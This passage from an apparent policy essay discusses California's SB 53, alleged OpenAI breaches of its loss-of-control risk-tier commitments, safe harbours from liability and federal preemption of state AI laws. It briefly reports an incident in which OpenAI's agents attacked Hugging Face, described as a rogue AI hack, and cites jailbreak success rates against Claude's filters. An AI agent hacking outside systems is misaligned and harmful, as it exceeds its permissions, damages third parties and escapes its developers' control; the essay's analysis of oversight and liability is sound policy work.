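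- In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches of SB 53. The framework that OpenAI published in May commits it to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. By Nolan and Forlini's account, OpenAI had done this for none of its three major releases since. It did test the models under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that this does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

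The dispute over risk tiers is a question of fact that anyone can check by reading the published reports, which is an advantage of SB 53. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to resolve because the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the condition. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. They could read frameworks the same way, since otherwise a company could use its own vague drafting as a defence.

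The Midas Project's newsletter, Model Republic, concludes that companies' commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for failures, so its list of failures can't show how often companies keep their word when doing so is against their interests.

SB 53 also did little about the most serious known incident. California said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). When the state sued in November, the California Attorney General's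 Office cited the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance on the front of its complaint, not SB 53. The complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", so a state can use a developer's written policy against it in court without enforcing the law that required the policy.

There is evidence that some of the safeguards frameworks call for are effective. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a filter for dangerous questions and answers cut the success rate of automated attempts to bypass Claude's restrictions from 86% to 4.4%. This laboratory figure covers one safeguard against one kind of misuse and doesn't measure how many attacks a framework prevents, but a law could require figures like it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate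 such evidence for later policy, and add that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models.

### Arguments about safe harbours

Supporters argue that a safe harbour gives companies certainty. Negligence is a vague standard, and juries apply it after a disaster, when the missing precaution looks obvious. A developer that can't tell how much care will satisfy a jury may spend far too much or keep a useful product off the market. A developer that knows the safe harbour's conditions can budget for them, and an insurer can check them. A 2018 Ohio law of this kind gives companies a defence to some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard.

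Suppose a developer can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | $5 million | $90 million | $95 million |
| Procedures plus strong monitoring | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| Everything its lawyers can think of | $60 million | $45 million | $105 million |

The middle programme is best for society. Fear of an unpredictable jury might push the developer to the most expensive programme. In that case, even a safe harbour for written procedures would be an improvement, because it would reduce the cost to society from $105 million to $95 million. But if negligence law would have led the developer to install monitoring, the same safe harbour makes society worse off, because the developer saves $15 million by dropping the monitoring and other people suffer $40 million more harm. Legal certainty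 is valuable only if legislators certify the right programme, and nobody knows yet which one that is for advanced AI.

Critics of the Illinois bill thought its conditions were too easy to meet, and experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) called the bar "very low". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), but an advocacy group's poll on a question worded that way is weak evidence about the details of a bill. The lawyer Elena Gurevich, quoted by PPC Land, made the better objection that liability would be "reduced to compliance rituals". Edelman's research suggests that judges tend to treat employers' procedures this way even when no statute requires it.

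A safe harbour can also keep evidence from coming out. The Post Office's claims about its controls failed because the subpostmasters' lawyers obtained Fujitsu's internal fault records. If a statute had protected any company with a published set of controls, the judge might have ended the case before the lawyers saw those records.

One good argument for a narrower safe harbour is that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from measuring their safeguards openly. A law could protect a developer that publishes how often its safeguards fail and fixes the problems it finds, but only for the version it tested and the failures it disclosed. In the hospital case, the developer would lose this protection because its published results did not show that the model could break into a network. That seems right, since the families could then ask a jury whether a careful developer would have used a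 better test.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override all the state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or Congress.

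Two proposals in Congress would go further. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published the text, so it was impossible to tell whether the draft would also displace ordinary negligence claims. If it did, the families in the hospital case could lose their main American remedy unless the new duty allowed them to sue.

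California, New York and Illinois already defer in part to federal law by allowing a developer to comply through a federal standard that the state designates as substantially equivalent. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires outside audits at least as rigorous as its own. If Congress passed a three-year preemption in early 2027 that covered the Illinois law, it would bypass that condition, and the audits due to begin in 2028 could not start before 2030.
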